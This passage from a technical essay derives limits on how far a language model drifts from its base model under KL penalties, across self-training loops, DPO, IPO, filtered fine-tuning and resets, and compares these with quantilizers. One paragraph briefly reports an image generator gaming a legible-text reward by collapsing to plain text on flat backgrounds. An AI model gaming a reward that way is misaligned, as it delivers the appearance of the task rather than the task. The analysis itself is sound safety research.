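When the objective averages over prompts, the limit applies only to the average drift. Suppose the model gains 0.5 in reward and drifts 1 nat on each of 99 prompts out of 100. With β = 0.1, each of those prompts has a net gain of 0.4 after the penalty. The model can then drift 396 nats on the last prompt, with no gain in reward there, and still match the base model's average penalized score. The limit holds on every prompt only if the model's penalized score is at least as high as the base model's on every prompt, as it is for the exact tilt.

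### Tighter limits for the exact tilt

A single exact tilt makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, a limit that Shu and colleagues also state. Relative to the original model, the exponent in this limit stays at R/β if the anchor is frozen but grows with every round if the anchor moves.

A short calculation gives a second limit on KL divergence, which is tighter than R/β when the penalty is strong. Write s for 1/β, and let E_s and Var_s be the mean and variance under the tilt by exp(s·r(y)), whose normalizing constant is Z(s). The drift at s is

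D(s) = s · E_s[r] − log Z(s).

The derivative of log Z(s) is E_s[r], and expected reward rises along the path of tilts at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. Differentiating D(s), two terms cancel and leave

dD/ds = s · Var_s(r).

A reward with range R is never more than R/2 from the middle of its range, so its variance is at most R²/4. Integrating s · R²/4 from 0 to 1/β gives

KL(π*‖π₀) ≤ R²/(8β²).

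This bound is smaller than R/β whenever R/β is less than 8. In the yes-or-no example with β = 1, it is 0.125 nats, close to the actual drift of 0.111.

The exact worst case comes from differential privacy, a field that studies how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's data. One of its standard tools, the exponential mechanism, chooses outputs with probabilities that grow exponentially with a score, just as a tilt does. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, credit the quadratic limit to earlier work and prove the best possible one. Writing η for R/β, it is

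η/(e^η − 1) + log((e^η − 1)/η) − 1.

| R/β, the simple limit (nats) | R²/(8β²) (nats) | Exact worst case (nats) | Limit on density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 148 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 50 | 16.0 | 485 million |

With a pass/fail reward, drift is largest when the base model succeeds at a particular rate. When R/β is 10, that rate is about once in 2,450 attempts, and the tilt raises it to 90%, with 6.7 nats of drift. The model drifts less on an easier task because its success rate has less left to gain. It also drifts less on a much harder task, because the penalty outweighs the reward. At β = 0.1, the Sudoku that the base model solves once in a million attempts reaches a success rate of only 2.2%, with 0.19 nats of drift.

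The limit on density ratios fails much more easily than the limit on KL divergence, because a small training error can make a rare output far more likely while barely changing the average drift. Suppose β = 0.1 and an output has a probability of one in a billion under both the base model and the tilt. A model that raises this probability to 0.5%, and otherwise keeps the tilt's proportions, is only 0.07 nats from the tilt, so its penalized score is only 0.007 below the maximum. But the output is now five million times more likely than under the base model, and the limit is 22,000.

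### Adding a penalty toward the previous round

A developer may want small steps between rounds as well as a limit on the total. One way to get both is to use two penalties, with strength β toward the base model and strength α toward the previous round's model. Round t then maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀) − α · KL(π‖π_{t−1}).

Collecting the logarithms as before gives the optimum:

log π_t(y) = ( r(y) + β · log π₀(y) + α · log π_{t−1}(y) ) / (α + β) + constant.

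Subtract log π₀(y) from both sides, and write L_t(y) for log(π_t(y)/π₀(y)) and ρ for α/(α + β). Up to a constant,

L_t(y) = r(y)/(α + β) + ρ · L_{t−1}(y).

Each round keeps a fraction ρ of the previous log ratio and adds the same amount of new reward. Since L₀ is zero, this is a geometric series, and its sum is

L_t(y) = (r(y)/β) · (1 − ρ^t).

As t grows, ρ^t goes to zero and the model approaches the tilt that a frozen anchor alone would produce in one round. So β sets this limit, and α affects only how quickly the model approaches it.

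With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and R = 1, ρ is 0.9, and the multiplier on the reward is 10 · (1 − 0.9^t). The last column below gives the multiplier if the developer keeps only the penalty toward the previous model.

| Round | Multiplier on r(y) | Limit on density ratio | Worst-case drift (nats) | Multiplier without the frozen anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 60 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
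| 20 | 8.8 | 6,500 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Limit | 10 | 22,000 | 6.7 | none |

In the first round, a multiplier of 1.0 is hard to tell from 1.1, so a developer who watched only the early rounds could easily miss the difference between the two loops. Raising α to 9.9 would slow the first loop, so that it takes about 69 rounds instead of about 7 to get halfway to its limit, without changing the limit.

Theorists have studied closely related recursions. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines a fixed regularizer with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, and proves that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) mixes the previous policy with a fixed reference before each update. With a constant step size, this also reduces the influence of earlier policies by a constant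 factor at each update.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, train an image generator with two penalties. One penalizes divergence from a running average of the model during training, and the other penalizes divergence from the pretrained model with its usual sampling guidance. In one experiment, they let the running average follow the model more quickly. Training sped up, but divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied a reward for legible text.

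In the exact formula, a faster-moving reference would only bring the model to the same limit sooner. Zhu and colleagues' method departs from that formula in at least two ways. It approximates the likelihoods, and it multiplies the frozen penalty by each image's reward, so an image with zero reward does not carry this penalty. They chose this scaling to speed up early learning, but because of it, R/β is not guaranteed to bound the total drift in their system.

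### When the reward changes between rounds

A frozen anchor also limits drift when the reward changes between rounds. If round t uses the reward r_t, its exact optimum is the tilt of π₀ by exp(r_t(y)/β), which doesn't depend on rewards from earlier rounds. As long as every reward has a range of at most R, every round's model stays within the same limits, even if the rewards contradict one another or are completely wrong.

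With two penalties, a reward's weight in the log ratio shrinks each round, whereas with a moving anchor alone it would stay constant. The reward from k rounds ago has weight ρ^k/(α + β), so when ρ is 0.9, a reward from 20 rounds ago has 12% of the weight of the current one. The weights add up to (1 − ρ^t)/β, which is always less than 1/β, so the log ratio still can't exceed R/β.

The guarantee depends on R staying fixed, but R can change when a developer retrains the reward model between rounds. Suppose the new reward model ranks every output exactly as the old one did, but its scores span a range of 10 instead of 1. With β still at 0.1, the limit on drift rises from 10 nats to 100, and the limit on density ratios from 22,000 to about 10⁴³. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. If the scale keeps growing every round, no single limit covers the whole run.

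If a reward has no maximum or minimum, R is undefined, but drift may still be finite. For the normally distributed rewards considered earlier, a frozen anchor gives a drift of 1/(2β²) in every round, or 50 nats at β = 0.1. That figure depends on the shape of the distribution, and the result can be far worse for heavy-tailed rewards.

A model that rewards itself can make the range grow without retraining a separate reward model. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop in which the reward for an output is the current model's log probability of producing it, and the reference model is updated every round. They prove that a poor starting model's effect on their error bound decays exponentially with the number of rounds, and suggest this explains why such loops succeed.

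Freezing the anchor would not be enough to stabilize this loop. With the previous model's log probability as the reward, the exact optimum is

log π_t(y) = log π₀(y) + (1/β) · log π_{t−1}(y) + constant.

After round t, the model's probabilities are therefore the base model's probabilities raised to a power c_t and rescaled, where c₀ = 1 and c_t = 1 + c_{t−1}/β. If β is 2, the power settles at 2, a moderate sharpening. If β is 1, the power grows by 1 every round. If β is 0.1, it goes from 1 to 11, 111 and 1,111, and the model collapses onto the base model's most likely outputs. Each round widens the gap between the log probabilities of likely and unlikely outputs, and that gap is the next round's reward range.

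Clipping every reward to a fixed interval restores the guarantee, because the width of the interval then serves as R however the reward model or the self-judging model scores outputs. But clipping gives the same reward to all outputs that score beyond the same end of the interval. If the scale of the rewards grew tenfold, most of them might be clipped to one end or the other, making the reward nearly pass/fail.

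Normalizing is a weaker remedy. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation cancels any uniform change of scale, so the tenfold growth would have no effect. But it caps outliers only if the group of outputs is finite. Zhu and colleagues normalize within groups of 24 images in their main experiments. In a group of K, every normalized reward lies between −√(K − 1) and √(K − 1), so the range is at most 2√(K − 1), or 9.6 for K = 24. This limit is nearly ten times the range of a raw reward between 0 and 1. Normalizing also magnifies trivial differences. If half the images in a group score 0.500 and half score 0.501, their normalized rewards are as far apart as if the scores had been 0 and 1.

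GRPO has the same problem when the reward is a pass/fail test. If a fraction p of the current model's answers pass, dividing by the standard deviation changes the reward gap between passing and failing from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)). As the model improves, this gap grows from 2 when half the answers pass to about 10 when 99% do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shows that the success rate can have more than one resting point even though the reference is fixed, and that 100% is almost always one of them.

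On the task where 30% of the base model's answers pass, a frozen anchor holds the success rate at 54% with the raw reward and β = 1. With the normalized reward and the same β, exact optimization raises the success rate to 79% in the first round and above 99.9% by the ninth. With the normalized reward and β = 2, it settles near 54%. Total drift stays below the pass/fail ceiling of 1.20 nats in all three cases. That ceiling is much higher for a task on which the base model rarely succeeds, and the stated β is a poor guide to how close the model will come to it.

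### A price on drift and a maximum on drift

Under a penalty of a given strength, how far the model drifts depends on how much drifting increases the reward. A constraint instead sets a maximum, because the developer chooses a number K and accepts only models with KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K.

A penalty on divergence and a constraint on it have closely related solutions. A tilt maximizes the penalized objective. If its divergence from π₀ is exactly K nats, it also has the highest expected reward of any model within K nats of π₀, because a model with a higher reward and no more divergence would score higher on the penalized objective. So a constraint amounts to a penalty with β adjusted until the divergence reaches K.

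A penalty and a constraint behave differently when the reward changes scale. In the yes-or-no example, a penalty with β = 1 and a constraint of K = 0.11 nats both produce a model that says "yes" 73% of the time. If the reward is ten times larger, the model trained with the penalty moves to odds of 22,000:1 in favour of "yes", while the constrained model stays at 73%.

A penalty is safer than a constraint when the reward contains almost no information. Suppose all outputs score within 0.01 of one another, perhaps because of noise in the judge. With β = 0.1, the exact optimum drifts by at most 0.00125 nats, because drifting further would gain almost no reward. A constraint of 5 nats allows the model to drift by the full 5 nats to fit that noise.

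Some systems try to approximate a constraint by adjusting β during training. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, describes the controller used in the 2019 paper that first applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models. After each update, the controller computes the relative error e = (KL − target)/target, clips e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e, so β rises when the KL is above the target and falls when it is below. An early version of PPO instead doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target.

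Drift can exceed the target. The 2019 controller changes β by at most 2% per update, so it needs 117 updates to offset a tenfold increase in reward scale, and the model may overshoot in the meantime. The controller also weakens the penalty whenever drift is below target, which can eventually make the penalty negligible. On the task with a 30% pass rate, a pass/fail reward can't produce more than 1.20 nats of drift. With a target of 5 nats, the controller would cut β by 2% at every update and never reach the target. After a thousand updates, β would be less than a hundred-millionth of its starting value, and the penalty would barely limit drift under a new reward. Setting a minimum β prevents this, and the R/β limit then holds with that minimum in place of β.

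Lambert reports that developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for training reasoning models, dropped the KL penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, and they settled on β = 0.

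Much of the recent work on regularization addresses drift between the model in training and the model that generated its data. In long tasks with many tool calls, the generating model may be several updates behind. Zhang therefore measures the KL penalty from the generating model. This keeps each update close to its samples and removes the need for a separate reference model, but the generating model changes during training, so the R/β limit on total drift does not apply.

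Without the penalty, drift does not necessarily keep growing. Lambert shows a public training run of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with no penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the model's divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, while the reward kept increasing. However, nothing in the run's objective would have stopped the divergence from rising further.

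## Does the bound hold when rounds filter samples and fine-tune on them?

The R/β limit assumes that training maximizes a reward minus a penalty. A loop that only filters samples and fine-tunes on them instead minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the kept samples. This loss has no upper bound, so there is no finite reward range to use as R.

Filtering alone can push a model past the limit. On the task where 30% of the base model's answers are correct, R = 1 and β = 1 give a limit of 1 nat. A model that imitates only the correct answers drifts by log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. Its penalized score is 1 − 1.20 = −0.20, below the base model's 0.30, so it doesn't meet the condition that the R/β proof requires. Shu and colleagues explain that the penalized optimum leaves some probability on lower-scoring answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, whereas training only on successes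 can concentrate the model's probability too much.

A developer can add a KL penalty toward π₀ to the fine-tuning loss. Whether this limits total drift depends on how the loss measures the fit to the filtered data.

### A penalty added to the likelihood loss

Let f_t be the filtered output of the previous round's model. If the filter accepts a share a of the samples, f_t(y) is π_{t−1}(y)/a for outputs that pass and zero for the rest. Shu and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on weighted samples amounts to minimizing KL(f‖π), where f is the sampling distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled. A hard filter uses weights of 1 and 0. With a penalty toward the base model, round t therefore minimizes

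KL(f_t‖π) + β · KL(π‖π₀).

Comparing the trained model with the base model, as in the R/β proof, now gives only KL(π_t‖π₀) ≤ KL(f_t‖π₀)/β. This doesn't settle whether drift stays bounded, because f_t comes from the previous model and may already be far from π₀. The conditions that hold at the minimum give two better bounds. Both come from the calculation below, not a published theorem, and the second may be loose.

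Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the total probability at one. At the minimum,

f_t(y)/π_t(y) = β · log(π_t(y)/π₀(y)) + μ,

where μ is the same for every output. It can't be negative. Both models' probabilities add up to one, so at least one output is no likelier than under the base model. Its log ratio is zero or less, and the left side is never below zero, so μ must be at least zero.

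Multiplying the equation by π_t(y) and adding over all outputs gives 1 = β · KL(π_t‖π₀) + μ. Since μ is at least zero,

KL(π_t‖π₀) ≤ 1/β.

This limits total drift in every round, whatever the training data.

The limit on density ratios depends on the acceptance rate. Since μ ≥ 0 and f_t(y) ≤ π_{t−1}(y)/a,

β · log(π_t(y)/π₀(y)) ≤ π_{t−1}(y) / (a · π_t(y)).

If an output is at least as likely as it was in the previous round, the right side is at most 1/a, so its log ratio is at most 1/(βa). If it has become less likely, its log ratio is lower than in the previous round. All log ratios start at zero, so by induction, in every round,

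log(π_t(y)/π₀(y)) ≤ 1/(β · a_min),

where a_min is the lowest acceptance rate so far. The filter can change from round to round without affecting the argument.

Suppose the developer keeps the top tenth of samples in each round and sets β = 4.34. The limit on the log ratio is 1/(4.34 × 0.1) = 2.30, so no output can become more than 10 times as likely as under the base model. In round one, the selected outputs have a probability of 10% under the base model. If the new model gives them a total probability of s, the condition for the minimum becomes

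log(s/(1 − s)) − log(0.1/0.9) = 1/(4.34 · s),

which gives s = 0.23. The selected outputs become 2.3 times as likely, whereas plain filtering would have made them 10 times as likely.

The next round selects the top tenth of the new model's outputs, which is a smaller part of the base distribution. The same equation applies to later rounds, with each round's share of the base distribution in place of 0.1.

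| Round | Share of base outputs selected | Their density ratio after training | Total drift (nats) | Total drift without the penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.3 | 0.07 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 3.7 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.0 | 0.11 | 6.9 |
| Limit | 1.1% | 9.1 | 0.14 | none |

The density ratio approaches 9.1, so the limit of 10 is fairly tight for this filter. Total drift stays below both of its limits, 2.30 nats and 1/β = 0.23 nats. With a fixed pass/fail test, the model stops changing after one round. Training raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so filtering the new model's answers produces the same f as before.

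The density limit loosens quickly as the filter gets stricter. If the acceptance rate falls to 1% in some round, the limit on the log ratio rises to 23 nats, which allows a density ratio of about ten billion, while the limit on total drift remains 0.23 nats. As with reward-based training, small training errors can also break the density limit. A model whose loss is ε above the minimum can be up to ε/β nats from the exact solution.

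The bound also depends on how the code averages the loss. The formulas above assume an average over the outputs that the filter keeps. If the code instead averages over all samples and counts each discarded one as zero, the fitting term is multiplied by the acceptance rate a, and the limit on the log ratio becomes 1/β for any a. At β = 4.34, this allows a density ratio of only 1.26 instead of 10.

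In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty of this kind by fine-tuning two 3-billion-parameter models on worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, then measuring changes in behaviours such as refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. Across 112 results, the average change from the starting model was 4.68 percentage points without a penalty, 3.80 with β = 0.1 and 2.29 with β = 0.5. The penalty reduced good changes as well as bad ones. The solutions came from fixed datasets, so the results are evidence about only one round of training.

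Elcock and colleagues compute their penalty from the two models' next-token distributions at each position. If both terms of the loss are averages over tokens, exact training would limit the divergence to 1/β at each position. With β = 0.5, that is 2 nats per token, or up to 1,000 nats over a 500-token output. The penalty clearly helped, but the theory guarantees very little at that strength.

### When the penalty has no effect

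Suppose a developer reverses the fitting term and minimizes

KL(π‖f_t) + c · KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is now infinite if the model gives any probability to an output that the filter rejected, so the model can only produce outputs that the filter accepted, however large c is.

In round one, f₁ is the base model restricted to its top fraction q. It is the closest distribution to π₀ in KL divergence among all those confined to that set, because it keeps the base model's relative probabilities. Both terms are therefore smallest at π = f₁, so c has no effect. The same holds in later rounds, so total drift after T rounds is T · log(1/q) for every value of c, the same as without a penalty.

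Whether the anchor works therefore depends on the direction of the KL divergence in the fitting term. KL(f_t‖π) is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something in the training data, but it allows the model to keep outputs that are absent from the data, so the penalty can pull probability back toward them. KL(π‖f_t) is infinite if the model gives any probability to outputs the filter has removed, so the penalty can't restore them.

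Ordinary fine-tuning uses the direction of KL divergence that works, but the theory behind some of these loops also uses the other direction. *Beyond Human Data* derives ReST-EM from expectation-maximization, which alternates between two optimization problems. The Generate step finds the distribution q that minimizes KL(q‖q*), where q* is the current model's distribution reweighted by reward. The Improve step then finds the model π that minimizes KL(q‖π). Adding a penalty toward π₀ to the Improve step gives the limits derived above, but adding it to the Generate step could not restore any output with zero reward.

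The reversed objective has an infinite reward range. If w_t(y) = f_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y), then

KL(π‖f_t) = KL(π‖π_{t−1}) − E_π[log w_t(y)].

This is the previous section's two-penalty objective with α = 1, β = c and reward log w_t(y). A hard filter gives rejected outputs a reward of minus infinity, so R/β is infinite.

A small amount of unfiltered data makes the range of log w_t finite. Suppose 1% of the training distribution is unfiltered output from the previous model and the other 99% is the top tenth of that output. The weight w_t is then 9.91 for selected outputs and 0.01 for the rest, so the range of log w_t is log 991, or 6.9. The total log ratio can't exceed 6.9/c after any number of rounds, and increasing c now does reduce it.

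### Direct preference optimization with a frozen reference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, with one output in each pair labeled as better. In a self-training loop, the current model can write both outputs and an automatic judge can pick the better one. The loss has no separate KL term, but it contains a reference model, and a developer can use π₀ as the reference in every round.

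DPO obtains its loss by rearranging the formula for the exponential tilt:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

Up to a constant, any model is therefore the exact optimum for a reward equal to β times its own log density ratio. DPO substitutes this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a judge prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

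−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ).

Xiong and colleagues describe DPO with a frozen reference as a search inside a fixed KL ball around the initial model. This is right if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of limited range. With enough data on all outputs, the optimum is then the tilt of π₀, so the R/β limit applies.

However, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the penalty fails at any strength β if one output always beats the other. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a 100% win rate only if the two rewards are infinitely far apart, so the optimal policy gives the losing output zero probability.

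In the yes-or-no example, suppose the judge prefers "yes" 80% of the time. The reward gap is log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 1 the optimum gives "yes" odds of 4:1. If the judge always prefers "yes", there is no finite optimum. The loss is 0.105 at odds of 9:1 and 0.010 at 99:1, and it keeps falling as the odds grow. A larger β makes the loss level off at lower odds, which can slow training, but there is still no finite optimum. With more outputs, if the judge ranks them all in a strict order, the model ends up writing only the top-ranked one.

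Preferences in a dataset can look deterministic even when the judge's aren't. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% may appear as 100% in a small sample. At that preference, five comparisons all favor the same output about a third of the time, and a single comparison always gives one output a win rate of 100%. Large language models have so many possible prompts and outputs that this can be a serious practical problem.

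A program that checks answers removes even the randomness from comparisons. Xiong and colleagues give an example in which a correct final answer has a utility of 1 and an incorrect one has a utility of 0. Under Bradley–Terry, the correct answer should win σ(1), or 73%, of comparisons. A reliable checker picks it every time, so the preferences imply an infinite gap in reward even though the utilities differ by only 1.

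Training a separate reward model can avoid this problem, though partly by accident. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that such models usually underfit deterministic preferences, so their scores remain finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, but stopping training early still limits how far the model moves.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the unbounded reward with the probability that an output beats one drawn from the sampling distribution. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so the reward's range R is 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO as a bounded preference term minus a KL penalty, and gives its solution in terms of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model. If a loop samples from the latest model but keeps the base model π₀ as the reference,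 the reward changes every round but its range stays at 1, so an exact solution is never more than 1/β nats from π₀.

For the judge that always prefers "yes", the two rewards now differ by one half. The optimal odds of "yes" are exp(1/(2β)), which is 1.65:1 at β = 1 and 148:1 at β = 0.1. The penalty limits drift again, though at β = 0.1 the model still answers "yes" more than 99% of the time.

IPO's guarantee also depends on having enough data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the IPO loss controls the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities, but not how close either stays to its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a winner and a loser 1% each and all other responses 98%. With β = 1 and only this pair in the dataset, the loss is lowest when the winner is 1.65 times as likely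 as the loser. The loss would be the same whether the pair's total probability stayed at 2% or rose to 99.9%, which would be a drift of 3.9 nats.

This is consistent with the proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that the optimum is unique, because their proof assumes that the compared outputs cover everything the reference model can produce. A finite dataset of long texts covers almost none of it, so the loss leaves the probability of most outputs undetermined.

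Poor coverage can also cause problems when the reward is bounded. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, construct a problem with four possible answers. In one version, the base model gives a decent answer (true reward 0.5) 50% of the time, an excellent answer (reward 1) 5% of the time, a bad answer (reward 0) 5% of the time, and another bad answer (reward 0) 40% of the time. The preference data happen to include neither of the two 5% answers, so training can assign the excellent one's reward to the bad one without contradicting the data.

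With β = 0.1, DPO then gives that bad answer a probability of 94%. The decent answer's probability falls from 50% to 6%, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. Both answers that appeared in the data become less likely, which researchers have also seen in real DPO training. A larger β avoids the collapse in this example, but the paper's appendix gives a more elaborate version in which the result is poor for every β.

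Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average density ratio rather than the average of its logarithm. This lowers the largest possible density ratio from exp(R/β) to about 1 + R/β, up to constant factors. When R/β is 10, the ratio is at most roughly 11 instead of 22,000. In the four-answer example with β = 0.1, the mislabelled answer gets 26% instead of 94%, and the decent answer rises to 72%. Their method also clips the difference between implied rewards, so widening the gap beyond a set point no longer lowers the loss. Their guarantee, like the others, assumes that the true reward has a finite range.

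### Restarting from the base weights

Some loops start every training step from the base model's weights. *AdaSTaR* (2025) calls this "resetting" and contrasts it with "accumulating", in which each round continues training the previous model. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) resets to avoid overfitting. *Beyond Human Data* also resets, explicitly to minimize drift from the base model.

A reset changes where training starts, but the previous round's model still generates the samples. If training fits them exactly, the new model equals f_t whether it started from the base weights or from the previous model, so repeated filtering produces the same drift with or without resets.

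Token sampling can carry drift forward in the same way, even without a filter. The ReST-EM experiments in *Beyond Human Data* use a sampling temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales. Suppose the base model gives two possible next words probabilities of 60% and 40%. If each round's model exactly learns the temperature-0.7 samples and then generates the next round's data at the same temperature, the distribution gets sharper every round. The likelier word's probability reaches 77% after three rounds, and its odds reach about 1.7 million to one after ten. Starting each round from the base weights would not change these figures.

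Resets help in practice because training is not exact. A limited number of updates can move the weights only so far, so resetting works somewhat like early stopping. But the number of updates may grow each round. Zelikman and colleagues normally use 40 training steps in the first round and 20% more in each later round, with no fixed limit. On that schedule, the sixteenth round trains the base model for about 616 steps. Without resets, the model would have gone through about 3,500 steps by the end of that round.

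A reset model can still move a long way from the base model. In Zelikman and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the base model solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions when prompted with a few examples. After 16 rounds, accuracy was 89.5% across sums of one to five digits. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 90%, its divergence from the base model on that problem is at least 3.8 nats. The training was meant to cause this drift, but a reset model would learn an unwanted change in the data just as readily.

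Resets seem to preserve more general ability. *Beyond Human Data* compared the two strategies on APPS, a set of programming problems. Performance on APPS was similar, but the reset model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data. Even with resets, most of the improvement on APPS came in the first round, and further rounds reduced performance on both tests.

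Another experiment in *Beyond Human Data* suggests that improvements pass from round to round through the samples. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one round of training on three times as many solutions from the base model gave an accuracy of 40.3%. Resetting the model each round but drawing new data from the latest one gave only slightly higher accuracy, 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three.

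If a developer combines resets with a KL penalty, only the penalty guarantees a limit. But the density limit of 1/(β · a_min) requires samples drawn from the previous model's own distribution. Sampling at a lower temperature breaks this condition, and so does one of STaR's main techniques. When the model gets a problem wrong, Zelikman and colleagues give it the correct answer, prompt it for reasoning that leads there, and then train on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt. Without the hint, the previous model might almost never have produced that reasoning, so f_t(y) can be far larger than π_{t−1}(y)/a. The 1/β limit on total drift still holds, because it does not depend on where the training data came from.

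## How strong must the penalty be to match a quantilizer?

The bounds so far limit drift for a given β. A developer who wants to match a particular quantilizer can solve for the β that gives the same limit. The answer depends on which of the quantilizer's properties has to match. For q = 0.01, a frozen anchor and rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.217 matches the quantilizer's largest density ratio, while β = 0.165 is enough to match its KL divergence. If the loop fine-tunes on filtered samples instead, matching the density ratio requires β = 21.7.

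### Three conversions from q to β

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and an exact tilt makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely. Setting exp(R/β) = 1/q and taking logarithms gives

β = R / log(1/q).

Taylor's cost theorem relies only on the maximum density ratio, so its guarantee applies in full to the tilt. The tilt's KL divergence at this β is also well below the quantilizer's. It is at most 0.62 nats compared with 2.30 for q = 0.1, and at most 2.11 compared with 4.61 for q = 0.01. The ratio limit is very sensitive to β. Rounding 0.217 down to 0.2 raises the limit from 100 to 148, and halving β squares it.

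A developer may only want to keep total drift below log(1/q). Under the bound KL ≤ R/β, a β of R/log(1/q) is again enough, and under KL ≤ R²/(8β²), a β of R/√(8·log(1/q)) is enough. Both bounds hold for the exact tilt, so the developer can use the smaller value, which is the square-root expression for any q above about 1/3,000. Harrison and Manurangsi's exact worst case allows a slightly weaker penalty, with β = 0.131 instead of 0.165 for q = 0.01. But weakening the penalty this much raises the ratio limit from 433 to about 2,070.

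For filtered fine-tuning with a penalty toward π₀, the limit on the log ratio is 1/(β·a), where a is the lowest acceptance rate in any round. If the filter keeps the top fraction q in every round and the developer wants a ratio limit of 1/q, then

β = 1 / (q · log(1/q)).

This β is in different units, because it weighs the KL divergence against a likelihood loss. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which samples a top-tenth filter keeps, so R doesn't appear in the formula. The acceptance rate doesn't have to correspond to the target ratio, and a filter that keeps 30% of samples needs β = 1/(0.3 · log 10) ≈ 1.45 for a ratio limit of 10. If the code averages the loss over all samples instead of only the kept ones, β = 1/log(1/q) is enough.

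| What matches the quantilizer (with R = 1) | Formula for β | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, exact tilt | R/log(1/q) | 0.434 | 0.217 |
| KL divergence, from the two simple bounds | smaller of R/log(1/q) and R/√(8·log(1/q)) | 0.233 | 0.165 |
| KL divergence, from the exact worst case | solved numerically | 0.206 | 0.131 |
| Density ratio, filtered fine-tuning | 1/(q·log(1/q)) | 4.34 | 21.7 |

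These values hold for any number of rounds with a frozen anchor. With a moving anchor, the log ratios from T rounds add up to at most T·R/β, so matching the quantilizer's density ratio limit of 1/q requires β = T·R/log(1/q). For ten rounds and q = 0.01, β is 2.17. The developer has to know T in advance. If a run planned for ten rounds continues to twenty, the ratio limit rises from 100 to 10,000.

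Ackermann and colleagues use the same conversion in the other direction. In one comparison, they keep the original reference and divide β by i in iteration i, which gives each iteration the same optimum as a run that resets its reference. On that schedule, keeping the original reference doesn't put a fixed limit on drift, because the ratio limit, exp(i·R/β), grows with each iteration.

### Why equal KL divergence does not mean equal safety

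Suppose a harmful event has a probability of one in a million under the base model. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that probability to at most 0.0001. Its KL divergence from the base model is 4.61 nats, but another model with the same divergence could produce the event more than a third of the time.

To find the exact figure, let δ be the event's base probability and x its probability under the new model. The cheapest way to reach x, in KL terms, is to keep the base model's relative probabilities within the event and outside it, and to change only the split between the two. The divergence is then

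x · log(x/δ) + (1 − x) · log((1 − x)/(1 − δ)).

With δ = 10⁻⁶, log(1/δ) is 13.82 and log(1 − δ) is negligible. Setting the divergence to 4.61 gives

13.82 · x − h(x) = 4.61, where h(x) = −x · log x − (1 − x) · log(1 − x).

The term h(x) is never more than 0.69, so we can ignore it for a first estimate of x = 4.61/13.82 = 0.333. At x = 0.333, h(x) is 0.637, which raises the estimate to (4.61 + 0.637)/13.82 = 0.379. Another step gives 0.381, and further steps barely change it. A bare limit of 4.61 nats therefore allows the event to happen about 38% of the time, 3,800 times as often as the quantilizer does.

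Making a rare action even rarer hardly helps. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the highest probability a model can give the action shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ) under a fixed KL limit, and in proportion to √δ under a fixed limit on chi-squared divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99, so all three limits can be set to match it.

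| Base probability of the event | Density ratio at most 100 | Chi-squared at most 99 | KL at most 4.61 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
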